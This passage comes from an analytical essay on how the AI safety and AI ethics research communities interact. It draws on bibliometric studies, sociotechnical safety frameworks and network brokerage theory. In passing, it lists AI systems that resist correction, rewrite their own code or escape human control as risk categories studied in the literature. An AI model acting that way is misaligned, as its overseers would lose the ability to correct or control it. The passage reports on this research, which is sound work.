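About 6% of the ethics papers that mention safety are confrontational, compared with less than 1% of the safety papers that mention ethics. One possible explanation is that ethics researchers who think safety takes attention from their work have a reason to argue with it, whereas safety researchers who think ethics is unimportant can ignore it. Another is that FAccT and AIES publish essays and critiques, which leave more room for such arguments than technical papers do. Safety researchers might also criticise AI ethics in forum posts instead, and the study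 may miss much of what people write on forums and social media.

Open disagreement is rare in most of science. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched nearly four million papers for sentences that cite other work and contain phrases that signal disagreement. They found disagreement in 0.31% of citing sentences. The rate ranged from 0.61% in the social sciences and humanities to 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. The average paper had about 30 citing sentences, so if disagreements were spread evenly, about one paper in six in the social sciences and humanities would contain at least one, compared with fewer than one in fifty in mathematics and computer science. A paper needs much more than one such sentence to count as confrontational, so 32 confrontational papers, or 0.9%, is not a low figure by the standards of computer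 science.

### Which ideas cross the gap

The 59 bridging papers concentrate on value alignment (getting an AI system to act on the right values) and other normative questions. None of them deals with adversarial robustness (keeping a system reliable when somebody feeds it inputs designed to make it fail), compared with about 20% of disengaged papers. If the bridging papers had the same mix of topics as the disengaged ones, we would expect about 12 on robustness, and the probability of finding none would be less than one in 100,000.

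Value alignment naturally brings the two fields together because neither can easily settle it alone. Safety researchers can train a model on people's preferences, but somebody must decide whose preferences to use and what to do when they conflict. Ethics researchers have worked on these questions for years. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks they address, they placed 95 ethics papers under the neglect of moral pluralism and related theory, and 26 under moral differences between cultures. An engineer can usually test a defence against adversarial inputs without answering such questions.

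The scoring rules also contribute to the result, because under the judge's instructions, a paper doesn't count as integrating the fields just for showing how a lack of robustness leads to discrimination. Technical ideas do cross between the fields, however. Thirty of the ethics papers deal with fairness that breaks down when the data change or contain outliers. This is a robustness problem, but the papers focus on a different harm. Both fields also use autoencoders, neural networks that learn a new way to represent data. Safety researchers use them to find interpretable concepts inside a model, and ethics researchers use them to study bias in a model's representations.

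Researchers can therefore adopt techniques from the other field without discussing its arguments, which seem to cross over mainly on questions about values. So a list of brokers made from the 59 papers would favour people who write about norms and would miss an engineer who brings a tool from one field into the other.

The two fields' papers are also becoming more alike in wording. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted titles and abstracts into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and found that the average similarity between the fields rose over the years. Safety papers moved towards the typical ethics paper more than ethics papers moved towards the typical safety paper. Part of the change may be superficial, since AI writing tools could be making all abstracts sound the same.

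### Bridging problems before communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that shared research problems are a better starting point than merging the two communities. The communities have different priorities and funders, and a forced merger could weaken lines of research that benefit from being separate. People can collaborate on a shared problem without agreeing about which risk matters most.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study misleading benchmarks, opaque training data, weak governance and systems whose decisions nobody can explain, but often with different aims. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations that help people hold somebody to account after a system fails, while safety researchers tend to want explanations that help them prevent the failure. The same tool might do both, and researchers who never read the other field's work may spend years reinventing what it already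 has.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also expect work on shared problems to bring the communities together eventually, by creating new research areas where they meet. Their study doesn't test this forecast. The co-authorship data give some reason to doubt it, because most collaborations stayed on one side even though half of the authors with at least two papers had written on both subjects.

The study's case for bridging has become more modest. An earlier version called bridging "the most viable epistemic and pragmatic path", whereas the October version presents it as one of several options that may suit different situations. Confrontation, for example, can expose whose evidence people treat as authoritative, and compromise can dilute regulation. The modest claim fits the evidence better, because the 59 papers show that bridging is possible, but the study doesn't measure whether they influenced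 anyone or solved problems that other papers could not.

### Is "disengagement" a fair name?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions between the fields. Their scores can show that a paper doesn't discuss the other field, but not that the omission was deliberate, and many papers have no reason to discuss it. The safety papers they cite as examples include one from 2011 on robots that learn by trial and error, published seven years before FAccT and AIES first met. Another presents an algorithm for sorting unlabelled data into groups. Neither omission amounts to a refusal, so "no engagement" would be a more accurate label.

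A fairer calculation would include only the roughly 1,150 papers that mention the other field, since their authors evidently know about it. If these include all the papers in the three rarer modes, about 14% do more than mention the field in passing. That share is still small, but it is about three times the 4.6% for the whole collection.

Specialists can also become insular without any dispute. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed about 77,000 papers on language processing and measured how widely those papers' citations were spread across fields. Their index of this spread fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, as researchers increasingly cited other work on language processing. Most other fields they examined didn't show such a decline, so growing insularity is not inevitable.

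The most useful comparison would be with another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer security and privacy. If the same scales also put 95% of those papers in the disengaged group, the figure would mostly reflect ordinary specialisation. A much lower figure would suggest that something unusual separates safety from ethics. It would also help to separate papers by purpose, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not do. A study of carbon emissions doesn't have to cover alignment research, but a paper on which AI risks regulators should tackle first leaves out something important if it ignores either field.

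The counts also depend on how the study defines each field. It counts everything at FAccT or AIES as ethics, and papers from its chosen laboratories and researchers as safety. Kapoor and colleagues' paper appeared at ICML, so it must be in the safety half, although its main subject is the power of large platforms. With only 59 bridging papers, a few cases like this could change the comparison between the fields. The study can also miss work published elsewhere, such as the 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

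The study doesn't track individual researchers, so it can't show whether those who wrote the 59 papers have colleagues in both communities or how bridging affected their careers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also decided against treating sociotechnical safety research as a separate category because they found it unclear what the term covers and how it differs from existing safety work. They call it a natural candidate for bridging, but their counts can't show how much of the bridging occurs in that research.

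## What does sociotechnical safety research join together?

Sociotechnical safety research is based on the idea that nobody can tell whether an AI system is safe by examining the system alone. The same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it, what they use it for, and whether anyone can step in when it fails. Ethics researchers have studied deployed systems this way for years. Sociotechnical research applies their approach to AI safety, including its concerns about catastrophe.

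### Why technical work might not be enough

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made the best-known case for the programme in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in 2023. Britain had just put £100 million into a new AI taskforce, and large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical agenda for AI safety could not answer the critical questions, and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

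The main reason for a sociotechnical approach, according to *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, is that an AI system is part of larger systems of people and institutions, which help determine the risk. Safety is also partly a question of values. Engineers can measure how often a model makes a mistake, but somebody has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable and who should bear the consequences. Lazar co-organised a workshop on the subject at Stanford in November 2023, described in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024). In the opening remarks, Lazar argued that the best hope for setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

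Krueger reached a similar conclusion from the existential-risk side in a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023). Krueger pointed out that safety is expensive, especially if a person has to supervise the system, and that it is a common good. A company that lowers the chance of human extinction pays the whole cost, while everybody shares the benefit. Companies will therefore spend too little on safety even if researchers find out how to achieve it.

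These arguments show that technical work is not enough, but they don't show that institutions could manage without it. A regulator can't require companies to use a method of control that nobody has invented. The word "only" in the *Science* article is defensible if the sociotechnical approach includes the technical work, as Lazar's remarks at Stanford suggest. But the claim is then less radical than it sounds.

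### Earlier proposals

Several people had already tried to reconcile the two sides, usually by questioning the distinction between near-term and long-term AI. In 2018 Seth Baum argued that people concerned about present AI and people concerned about future AI had more in common with each other than with researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest. He wanted both groups to share the goal of making any AI better for society, and to promote norms, technical research and policies that do so. A year later Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked the two sides to share research and foresight, because how people handle today's systems affects how well they can handle later ones.

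Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone wanted a shared vocabulary, and argued in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up separate questions, including how advanced a system is, when its effects will arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas asked the two sides to agree on policies even when their reasons differ, borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement". For example, one person might support outside testing of AI models to check for discrimination, and another to check whether the models give people help with weapons.

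*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) compared AI safety with research on fair machine learning and on systems that keep a human in the loop, using criteria other than time. It proposed four questions about each field: what its researchers value, how its mathematical problems relate to the real world, who takes part in reaching agreement, and what protection people have if the system fails. Later sociotechnical researchers also try to build methods that people in both AI safety and AI ethics can use.

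### Four levels of brokerage

*Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) describes four levels at which a broker can create value. The simplest is to make each group aware of the other's interests and difficulties. The second is to transfer a practice from one group to the other and explain it in terms the second group understands. The third is to draw an analogy between groups that seem irrelevant to each other, which can be hard for people who have spent years in one group and are used to saying "our situation is different". The fourth is synthesis, which means combining elements from both groups into a new belief or practice.

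Burt described what people do and deliberately set aside the content of their ideas, so placing papers on these levels takes some judgement. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean better research.

### Awareness: what the safety vocabulary leaves out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared real failures with three of the five problems from the 2016 paper that gave AI safety its engineering agenda. They posted their paper in January 2024, but its newest references date from 2020, so the work is older than the *Science* article.

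Raji and Dobbe examined the problem of learning without dangerous trials through two fatal crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla on autopilot. Both cars failed to recognise what was in front of them, but both had a human driver as a safeguard. Investigators found that Uber's managers seldom checked how their test drivers behaved, though they could have, and that the Tesla driver had relied too much on the automation. Improving only the cars' vision would have left these weaknesses in place.

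Raji and Dobbe's example of a system that is hard to supervise is a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. A Texas hospital had spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug was approved based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The example fits the problem loosely, since the trouble lay more in what Watson had learned from than in the difficulty of checking its answers.

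The 2016 paper treats damage a system does while pursuing its goal as an accident the designer did not intend. Raji and Dobbe reply that designers sometimes accept the harm knowingly. Their example is a lawsuit against Netflix, which had exposed subscribers' private viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations. Because the company benefited from the exposure, a theory of accidents does not cover the case.

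This paper's list of problems comes from AI safety, and its attention to power and to people outside the company comes from AI ethics. Its new element is the method of testing a theoretical list of dangers against accident reports and lawsuits. The brokerage is mainly at the level of awareness and runs in one direction, because all the lessons are for safety researchers. Raji also co-wrote *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count as radical confrontation, so one person can do both brokerage and confrontation.

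*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier survey by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, tries to correct a different misunderstanding, that AI safety is only about existential risk. They worried that this view drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt existential risk resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, nearly all peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noisy or unusual data, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes a system resisting correction or rewriting its own code.

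The survey's result depends heavily on its search terms and sources. It searched databases of published research for "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" also matches a lot of ordinary statistics. It left out web forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The survey shows that a large body of work on present-day systems can reasonably be called safety research, which is useful for ethics researchers to know, but it can't show that the people who call themselves the AI safety community see their field that way.

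### Transfer: methods from safety engineering

Much of what sociotechnical researchers bring to AI safety comes from safety engineering, which developed around hazardous industries and complex machinery, rather than from the AI safety or AI ethics communities. At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented a safety engineering method called System Theoretic Process Analysis. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then maps who or what controls each part of the system, identifies control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how they could lead to a loss.

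Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag possible fraud, and a caseworker is supposed to check every flag. The loss to prevent is that a family wrongly stops receiving money. An unsafe action would be to confirm a flag without reading the file, which could happen if the office gives each caseworker 200 files a day. The remedy might be a smaller workload, with no change to the model. The same steps would work for a laboratory trying to stop an AI assistant from helping someone make a pathogen.

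However, the method assumes that the analyst already knows which losses matter and that people have some control over the system. Workshop participants doubted that it would suit chatbots, which can take almost any input and produce almost any output. The method is weakest for the danger many safety researchers fear most, a system that escapes human control altogether.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) continues this line of work by drawing lessons from earlier technological disasters. (AUC is a common measure of a classifier's accuracy.) It recommends that organisations give safety staff senior posts, offer incentives to habitual critics, review near misses honestly, and keep records that let people trace decisions.

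Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, looks like a part of safety research that ethics researchers could use directly. Safety researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once, and then look for features that match a recognisable concept. An auditor of a model that screens job applications could use the same method to find a feature that is active when an application mentions a women's college, switch it off, and see whether the recommendations change. If they did, the model would have been relying on the applicant's sex or on something closely related to it.

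The last step is essential because a feature's label can be wrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research by Levinstein and Herrmann on tools that use a model's internal activity to try to detect whether it treats a sentence as true. Such a tool may instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation. Similarly, a "gender" feature might track a hobby or a type of college.

The history of autoencoders also shows that two fields can share a tool without a broker. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2019 ethics paper in which Amini and colleagues used an autoencoder to find kinds of faces that were rare in a training set, and their example of sparse autoencoders in safety is from 2023. The ethics researchers can't have got the idea from the later work. In a collection that ends in July 2025, sparse autoencoders still appear only in safety work.

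### Analogy: from one person's goals to many people's

Dylan Hadfield-Menell offered a neat analogy at the Stanford workshop. He had worked with Simon Zhuang on a standard problem in AI safety, in which a person cares about several things but gives an AI system a goal that includes only some of them. They proved that, under mild assumptions, if the system keeps optimising that incomplete goal, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for the person, because the system takes resources from everything the goal leaves out.

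Hadfield-Menell then replaced the several things with several people. Suppose a recommender system divides nine hours of programming among three groups of viewers, and each group's welfare is the natural logarithm of its hours. With three hours each, every group scores about 1.1. If the developers measure only the first two groups, the system can raise their scores by taking hours from the third, which then misses out on the benefits of optimisation and also ends up worse off than before. The third group's score drops to 0 when it has one hour left and to −2.3 when it has six minutes left, and it keeps falling without limit as the time approaches zero.

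The mathematics is the same in both versions, so a researcher who accepts it as a reason to worry about misaligned AI should also accept it as a reason to worry about exclusion. Some participants questioned how well the mathematics describes real systems, because it assumes that the things people care about are independent. For example, if the third group also enjoys the other groups' programmes, it is partly protected.

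The analogy is also weaker on motives. In the original problem, the person who wrote the incomplete goal suffers from it and has every reason to correct it. In the new version, the first two groups gain from the omission. The argument gives the third group a reason to demand a say but gives the others no reason to agree, which is a problem of power that the mathematics leaves out.

### Synthesis: new frameworks and a joint experiment

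The programme's most developed framework comes from Google DeepMind. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) propose testing each risk at three layers, which they illustrate with misinformation.

| Layer | What researchers examine | Question about misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its parts, such as training data | Does the model produce false statements? |
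| Human interaction | People using the system | Do users believe them? |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Do people lose trust in shared sources of information? |

Capability tests were already the main form of safety evaluation. Research on fairness and accountability contributed the concern with users and institutions, and safety engineering contributed the principle that a system can fail even if each part works. The new element is a single scheme for examining the same risk at every layer. A model that often makes false statements may do little damage if users expect fiction, while a more accurate one may do more if a hospital trusts it completely.

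Weidinger and colleagues also collected the existing evaluations of generative AI up to October 2023. Three quarters covered only text, and few covered users or society. Of the 83 evaluations they found for stereotyping and other harms of representation, 14 dealt with gender and occupation. Bo and colleagues write that studies with human participants are still rare in research on AI safety and ethics, though large experiments on emotional reliance and chatbot flattery have recently appeared.

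Weidinger and colleagues hope the framework will help coordinate the two communities. Their list of harms covers stereotypes, fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it suits people who worry about discrimination or misuse. It is less useful to people who worry about loss of control. One broad category mentions systems that circumvent human control, but none of the 21 detailed types of harm covers a system that pursues its own goals against its developers' wishes.

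In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) addresses human extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. The usual account, which Kasirzadeh calls the "decisive" hypothesis, is that a very powerful AI would cause such a catastrophe in one abrupt event. Under the alternative, "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change is similar, since individual emissions seem minor but together may do irreversible damage.

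Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to explain how this might happen, tracing how a disturbance spreads through connected parts and grows through feedback until it crosses a threshold. A thought experiment set in 2040 combines manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and violations of rights. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and false content has made public debate almost impossible. Each problem makes it harder for people to deal with the others.

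This thought experiment takes most of its harms from AI ethics and its outcome from AI safety. The causal link between them is new and gives someone who cares only about extinction a reason to study surveillance or propaganda. But a thought experiment can show only that such a path is conceivable. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely it is or where the threshold lies, so a funder can't use the argument to work out how much a privacy law would reduce existential risk. A supporter of the decisive hypothesis could also reply that societies have recovered from terrible crises, and that an AI that actively prevents recovery is a different kind of danger.

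There is a drawback for ethics researchers too. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms have existential implications. Somebody who loses a job because of a biased algorithm has suffered an injustice whether or not it contributes to a collapse. A research programme that ranked harms by how much they contribute to a collapse would neglect many of those that AI ethics exists to study.

Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment that Deep Ganguli of the AI company Anthropic presented at Stanford, combines the two agendas. It builds on Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow written principles. A language model ranks possible answers using the principles, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its predictions to adjust the original model. Anthropic's researchers had previously written the principles themselves.

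Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans. Participants voted on proposed principles and could add their own for others to vote on. The researchers kept the principles with enough support, then trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's own principles. The two models performed equally well, but the one trained on the public's principles showed slightly less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes.

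The training method came from AI safety, while the bias test and the concern about who writes the rules came from AI ethics. Combining them let researchers compare two groups of rule-writers using the same training method. Workshop participants objected that keeping only widely supported principles may favour the majority and that a sample of Americans can't represent other countries. Many also thought that adjusting a finished model comes too late to remove what it has already learned. The results Valenzuela and Harding report cover ability and bias, not misuse or loss of control, so the experiment joins a safety method to an ethics question more than it joins the two sides' main fears.

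STELA, a similar project at Google DeepMind, held discussions with members of four groups marginalised in the United States. The resulting rules also differed from the developers', and participants said the process made them feel empowered. The audience asked whether a leading AI developer could give its own product democratic legitimacy, especially since researchers had turned the discussions into rules.

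### A bridge or a third group?

Sociotechnical safety now has many of the features of a field. In July 2023 a Northwestern University centre hosted 32 scholars to discuss sociotechnical ways of measuring safety, according to CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*. The organisers of the Stanford workshop wanted to "crystallize" the approach, according to Stanford HAI's announcement, and Lazar and others left with plans to build a "subfield of sociotechnical AI safety", according to the Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. The research institute Data & Society has published a reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, which starts with the *Science* article. Delft has a Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab, which produced Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

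A new field wouldn't necessarily close the structural hole. Suppose M, the broker in the nine-person network, starts a group with three new colleagues who write only with M and one another. The newcomers may study both agendas, but M would still be the only person connecting them to either foursome, or the foursomes to each other.

The survey by Bo and colleagues gives some support to both views. Of their 93 respondents, 26 named sociotechnical research as their main area, and this group ran studies with human participants significantly more often than technical or governance researchers did, which suggests a distinct speciality. But 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area, so the boundaries are loose. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did.

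Methods are part of the reason. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate the usefulness of research with and without human participants for several risks. According to their statistical model, sociotechnical researchers preferred research with participants by 0.74 points for serious current risks, such as biased decisions, and by 0.41 points for serious future risks, such as human extinction. Technical researchers preferred it by 0.42 and 0.09 points. The model assumes the same gap between the disciplines for every risk, so it can't show whether the gap is wider for extinction. Both groups saw less advantage in studying people for future risks, which is understandable, since those risks have no victims to interview yet.

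Some interviewees also doubted that existing meeting places do much to connect the two fields. One thought the opportunities at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI were superficial and "didn't quite work this year". Another said the safety groups there "have money and presence". Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where researchers add human participants for appearances without letting them affect the conclusions.

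Compartmentalised coexistence is more common in safety papers than in ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest this may be because safety researchers have followed recent calls for a sociotechnical approach without integrating much from AI ethics, but they didn't test this explanation.

The best evidence that the programme still crosses the divide is its mix of participants. Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) include Krueger and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, alongside people who work on social media, democratic participation and open language models. Their *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict over priorities but finds "significant overlap" in the outcomes people want. The shared author list shows that people on different sides will sign a joint agenda, but later joint papers would be needed to show that they carried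 it out.

### Is the label too vague?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have some basis for complaining that the term is unclear, because people use it for different things. Krueger's talk was about the incentives of companies that might cause human extinction. MINT Lab's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?* describes a 2024 FAccT session that drew on safety engineering and studies of labour, and was meant to move the discussion beyond alignment and existential risk. Since people build and use every AI system, almost any study of AI could fit the term.

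Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, provide the most systematic evidence of vagueness. They narrowed 37,260 abstracts on language processing from 2022 to 2025 to 281 papers about making AI behave in socially desirable ways. When annotators labelled the intended system behaviour in each paper, the most common label was "underspecified". Many papers also left unclear whose judgement of good behaviour counted, and few gave a theoretical reason for their choices. In 75 papers, alignment meant optimising a model for preferences, usually without examining which values or norms lay behind people's ratings.

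This is a serious criticism of alignment research, but it applies less directly to Lazar and Nelson's programme. Dönmez and Falenska selected papers by keywords and subject, so many of the 281 may never have used the word "sociotechnical". They also judged the intended behaviour from abstracts, which can omit what the full papers explain.

To remedy this, they would require researchers to state four things: the behaviour they want, the values, morals or norms that make it desirable, the method for producing and testing it, and the theory that justifies these choices for a particular population. For example, researchers who want to "make the chatbot respectful" would have to say whose norms of respect apply, how they learned about those norms, and how they will check that the chatbot follows them. This would answer safety researchers' complaint that ethical demands are vague.

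Another reply is that Weidinger and colleagues' three layers specify what researchers have to examine beyond the model. A loose label also has some value at the start because it lets people work together before they agree on a definition, though they may later find that they agreed on little beyond the label.

A stricter definition could count a study as sociotechnical only if its conclusion about safety might change while the model stayed the same. Raji and Dobbe's analysis of car crashes meets this test, because closer supervision could have made the same software safer. A paper that only fits a model more closely to preference ratings does not meet it.

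## Why would a broker gain influence?

The sociological case for brokers starts from the observation that people who work together hear the same news and tend to form similar opinions. Someone with contacts in several groups should therefore hear more than someone with the same number of contacts in one group. *Network Brokerage* (Kwon et al., 2020) credits the idea of brokerage to Georg Simmel, who wrote about how a third party can influence two others, and to Mark Granovetter's work on acquaintances, though neither used the word.

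### Acquaintances as bridges

Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, defines the strength of a tie by the time two people spend together, the intensity of their feelings, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. Close friends tend to have overlapping social circles. If Ana is close to both Ben and Chloe, they will probably meet through her and get on, since each has a lot in common with her. Granovetter calls the unlikely alternative, in which Ben and Chloe have no tie, the "forbidden triad".

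It follows that close friendships rarely connect separate circles. Once Ben and Chloe know each other, Ana can reach Ben through Chloe, so her friendship with Ben is no longer the only route between them. Granovetter calls a tie that is the only route between two people a bridge, and bridges are therefore almost always weak ties. A rumour travels further through acquaintances, because if people tell only their close friends, many of those friends hear it two or three times and few outsiders hear it.

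Granovetter tested the idea on professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had found the job through a personal contact, only 17% saw that contact at least twice a week. Another 56% saw the contact less often but more than once a year, and 28% once a year or less. Close friends had more reason to help, but acquaintances were more likely to know about jobs the person hadn't already heard of. Another explanation is that most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so most tips would come from acquaintances even by chance. Granovetter couldn't rule this out because he had no data on how many acquaintances and close friends the workers had.

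About 84% of the tips came straight from the employer or through one go-between. This is a reason to be cautious about betweenness, which gives a path of four steps as much weight as a path of two. M, the broker in the nine-person network, lies on every shortest path between C and R, but news from C might never reach R.

A joint paper usually takes months of work, so it is a fairly strong tie. If acquaintances do most of the bridging, as Granovetter argued, counts of joint papers miss many of the people who carry news between AI safety and AI ethics. And if M is close to both A and P, who have never worked together, the three form a forbidden triad. A and P should eventually meet, so M shouldn't remain the only link between them.

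People who change employers, like the mid-career movers in the AI safety network, also gain acquaintances. Granovetter suggests that keeping up weak ties may be the most important result of professional meetings.

### Information and control

Burt moved the emphasis from the tie to the gap it crosses. On this view, the most important thing about a contact is whether they lead to people whom one's other contacts don't know. Burt illustrates this with two imaginary people, James and Robert, who have seven contacts each. James's contacts belong to one close group, while Robert's come from three separate groups and don't know one another.

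Robert hears a wider range of news and opinions than James does, and hears some of it earlier. Burt points out that timing matters even if the news eventually reaches everyone, because the people who hear it first can act first. Robert also gets practice in explaining one group's ideas to another, which can range from making each group aware of the other to combining their ideas. *Structural Holes Capstone, Cautions, and Enthusiasms* (2021) calls these advantages breadth, timing and arbitrage. Arbitrage normally means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Similarly, a broker takes ideas from a group that knows them well to one that doesn't. For example, a safety researcher who tells an ethics team about a standard way to look inside a model may seem very inventive to them.

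Brokers can also vouch for people. Granovetter proposes that people's trust in a leader depends heavily on whether someone they know can assure them that the leader is trustworthy. An ethics researcher who doubts a safety laboratory's motives might listen to a colleague who has worked there.

A second advantage comes from control. Simmel described the *tertius gaudens*, "the third who benefits" from a division between two others, and Burt's 1992 book *Structural Holes* applies the idea to negotiation. The third party can benefit even if the two sides aren't hostile, as long as neither has authority over the other and the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a government agency wants one report on both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and M is the only person who knows suitable researchers on both sides. M can then choose who takes part and strongly influence the terms.

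A broker can connect people instead of keeping them apart. *Structural Holes and Brokerage*, a chapter in an online textbook, contrasts the third who benefits with the *tertius iungens*, "the third who joins", who introduces people or helps them coordinate. A broker who does this gives up some control. After the agency's report, for example, the two teams can write to each other without going through M.

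The control advantage is probably weaker among researchers than among companies that buy and sell, because researchers publish their work and can email strangers. It should be stronger for things researchers don't publish, such as early results, job openings and frank opinions of possible collaborators.

A broker can have an information advantage without holding anyone back, but the advantage shrinks as the groups come to know each other. Burt (2015), in *Reinforced structural holes*, notes that a broker can learn something in one group and offer it to another without the two connecting. A person could therefore gain influence from the divide between AI safety and AI ethics while doing little to narrow it.

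### Measuring constraint

To test the theory, Burt needed a number that shows how few structural holes a person's network contains. The resulting index, *constraint*, is high when a person's contacts are few, or know one another, or all know the same central person. For person i, the formula is:

`C_i = Σ_j ( p_ij + Σ_q p_iq × p_qj )²`

Here j is each of i's contacts in turn, and q is each of the other contacts. The term p_ij is the share of i's ties, or of the time and effort i puts into them, that goes to j. The product p_iq × p_qj is the share that reaches j through q. The sum in brackets therefore measures how hard it is for i to avoid j. Squaring it gives extra weight to contacts i depends on heavily.

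Suppose i divides time equally among four contacts, so each gets a direct share of 0.25. If none of the four know one another, there are no indirect shares. If they form two separate pairs, each contact divides time equally between i and one partner, so each contact's indirect share is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. If all four know one another, each divides time equally among four ties, so each contact's indirect share is 3 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.1875.

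| i's four contacts | Direct share | Indirect share | Sum, squared | Constraint (four contacts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't know one another | 0.25 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| Form two separate pairs | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.56 |
| All know one another | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.191 | 0.77 |

The middle row describes M, whose co-authors are A and B on one side and P and Q on the other. C, whose three co-authors have all written with one another, has a constraint of 0.93. The figures for M and C exclude ties to people outside the immediate circle, as do Burt's in the study of managers below. Including A's papers with C and D, and the equivalent papers on the ethics side, would lower M's constraint to 0.39, because A would depend less on B. Burt usually multiplies the index by 100 and reports it in points.

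### A study of 673 managers

Burt studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. An online survey asked each manager for one change that would improve the supply chain and the names of anyone they had discussed it with. It also asked who they most often discussed supply-chain matters with, and how often those people talked to one another. About two thirds of the managers (455) completed the survey. Data on pay, evaluations and promotions came from company records.

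The company had many structural holes. Burt counted 514 ties among its 89 most senior supply-chain people, but only 15 of those ties directly linked managers in different business units. Most of the rest were within a unit or ran through headquarters.

Burt then compared managers of the same rank, role, age, education, type of business unit and location. Among the lowest-ranked managers, each additional point of constraint went with a salary only $7 lower, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The gap was $221 a point for senior managers and $688 a point for executives, so an executive with 20 more points of constraint than a similar colleague would earn nearly $14,000 a year less.

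Burt's explanation is that senior people largely define their own jobs. They have to work out which projects are worthwhile and whom to bring together, and a wide network helps with both. A junior manager with fixed tasks has less use for such a network. If the same is true in research, a professor who chooses the laboratory's projects should gain more from contacts in both AI safety and AI ethics than a doctoral student whose supervisor has already chosen the topic.

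Other rewards didn't depend on rank in this way. At every level, managers with low constraint received better evaluations and were more likely to be promoted or get an above-average raise. In the year after the survey, 42% of managers got a promotion or such a raise. In Burt's model, which also accounted for age, the chance was 68% for a manager with 10 points of constraint and 28% for one with 100.

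Burt asked two senior managers, who ran supply chains in two of the company's largest units, to rate the managers' 455 ideas without seeing who had proposed them. They scored each idea from one to five by how much value it could generate. Ideas from the least constrained third of managers averaged 2.4, and those from the most constrained third averaged 1.5. Both judges dismissed 14% of the first group's ideas and 43% of the second's. One judge described the unrated ideas as "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny".

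One highly rated proposal was to involve supply-chain managers before engineers wrote a particular vendor into a contract, so that the company could buy in bulk from preferred suppliers. To propose this, somebody had to notice how the engineers' habits raised the supply-chain group's costs.

Executives also had better ideas than junior managers on average, and more educated managers had better ideas than less educated ones. Both differences disappeared when Burt compared managers with the same constraint. The ratings depend on who judged, though. The two judges were responsible for large operations and may have preferred ideas about coordination between groups, which brokers are well placed to suggest. Burt accepted their view because people in their position decided which ideas the company rewarded.

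The kind of gap a manager crossed didn't seem to matter. Managers with contacts outside their own business unit received better evaluations than those who connected groups within it, but this difference also disappeared among managers with equal constraint. A safety researcher who links interpretability specialists with policy analysts might therefore gain as much as one who links safety with ethics, perhaps more easily.

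### What happened to the good ideas

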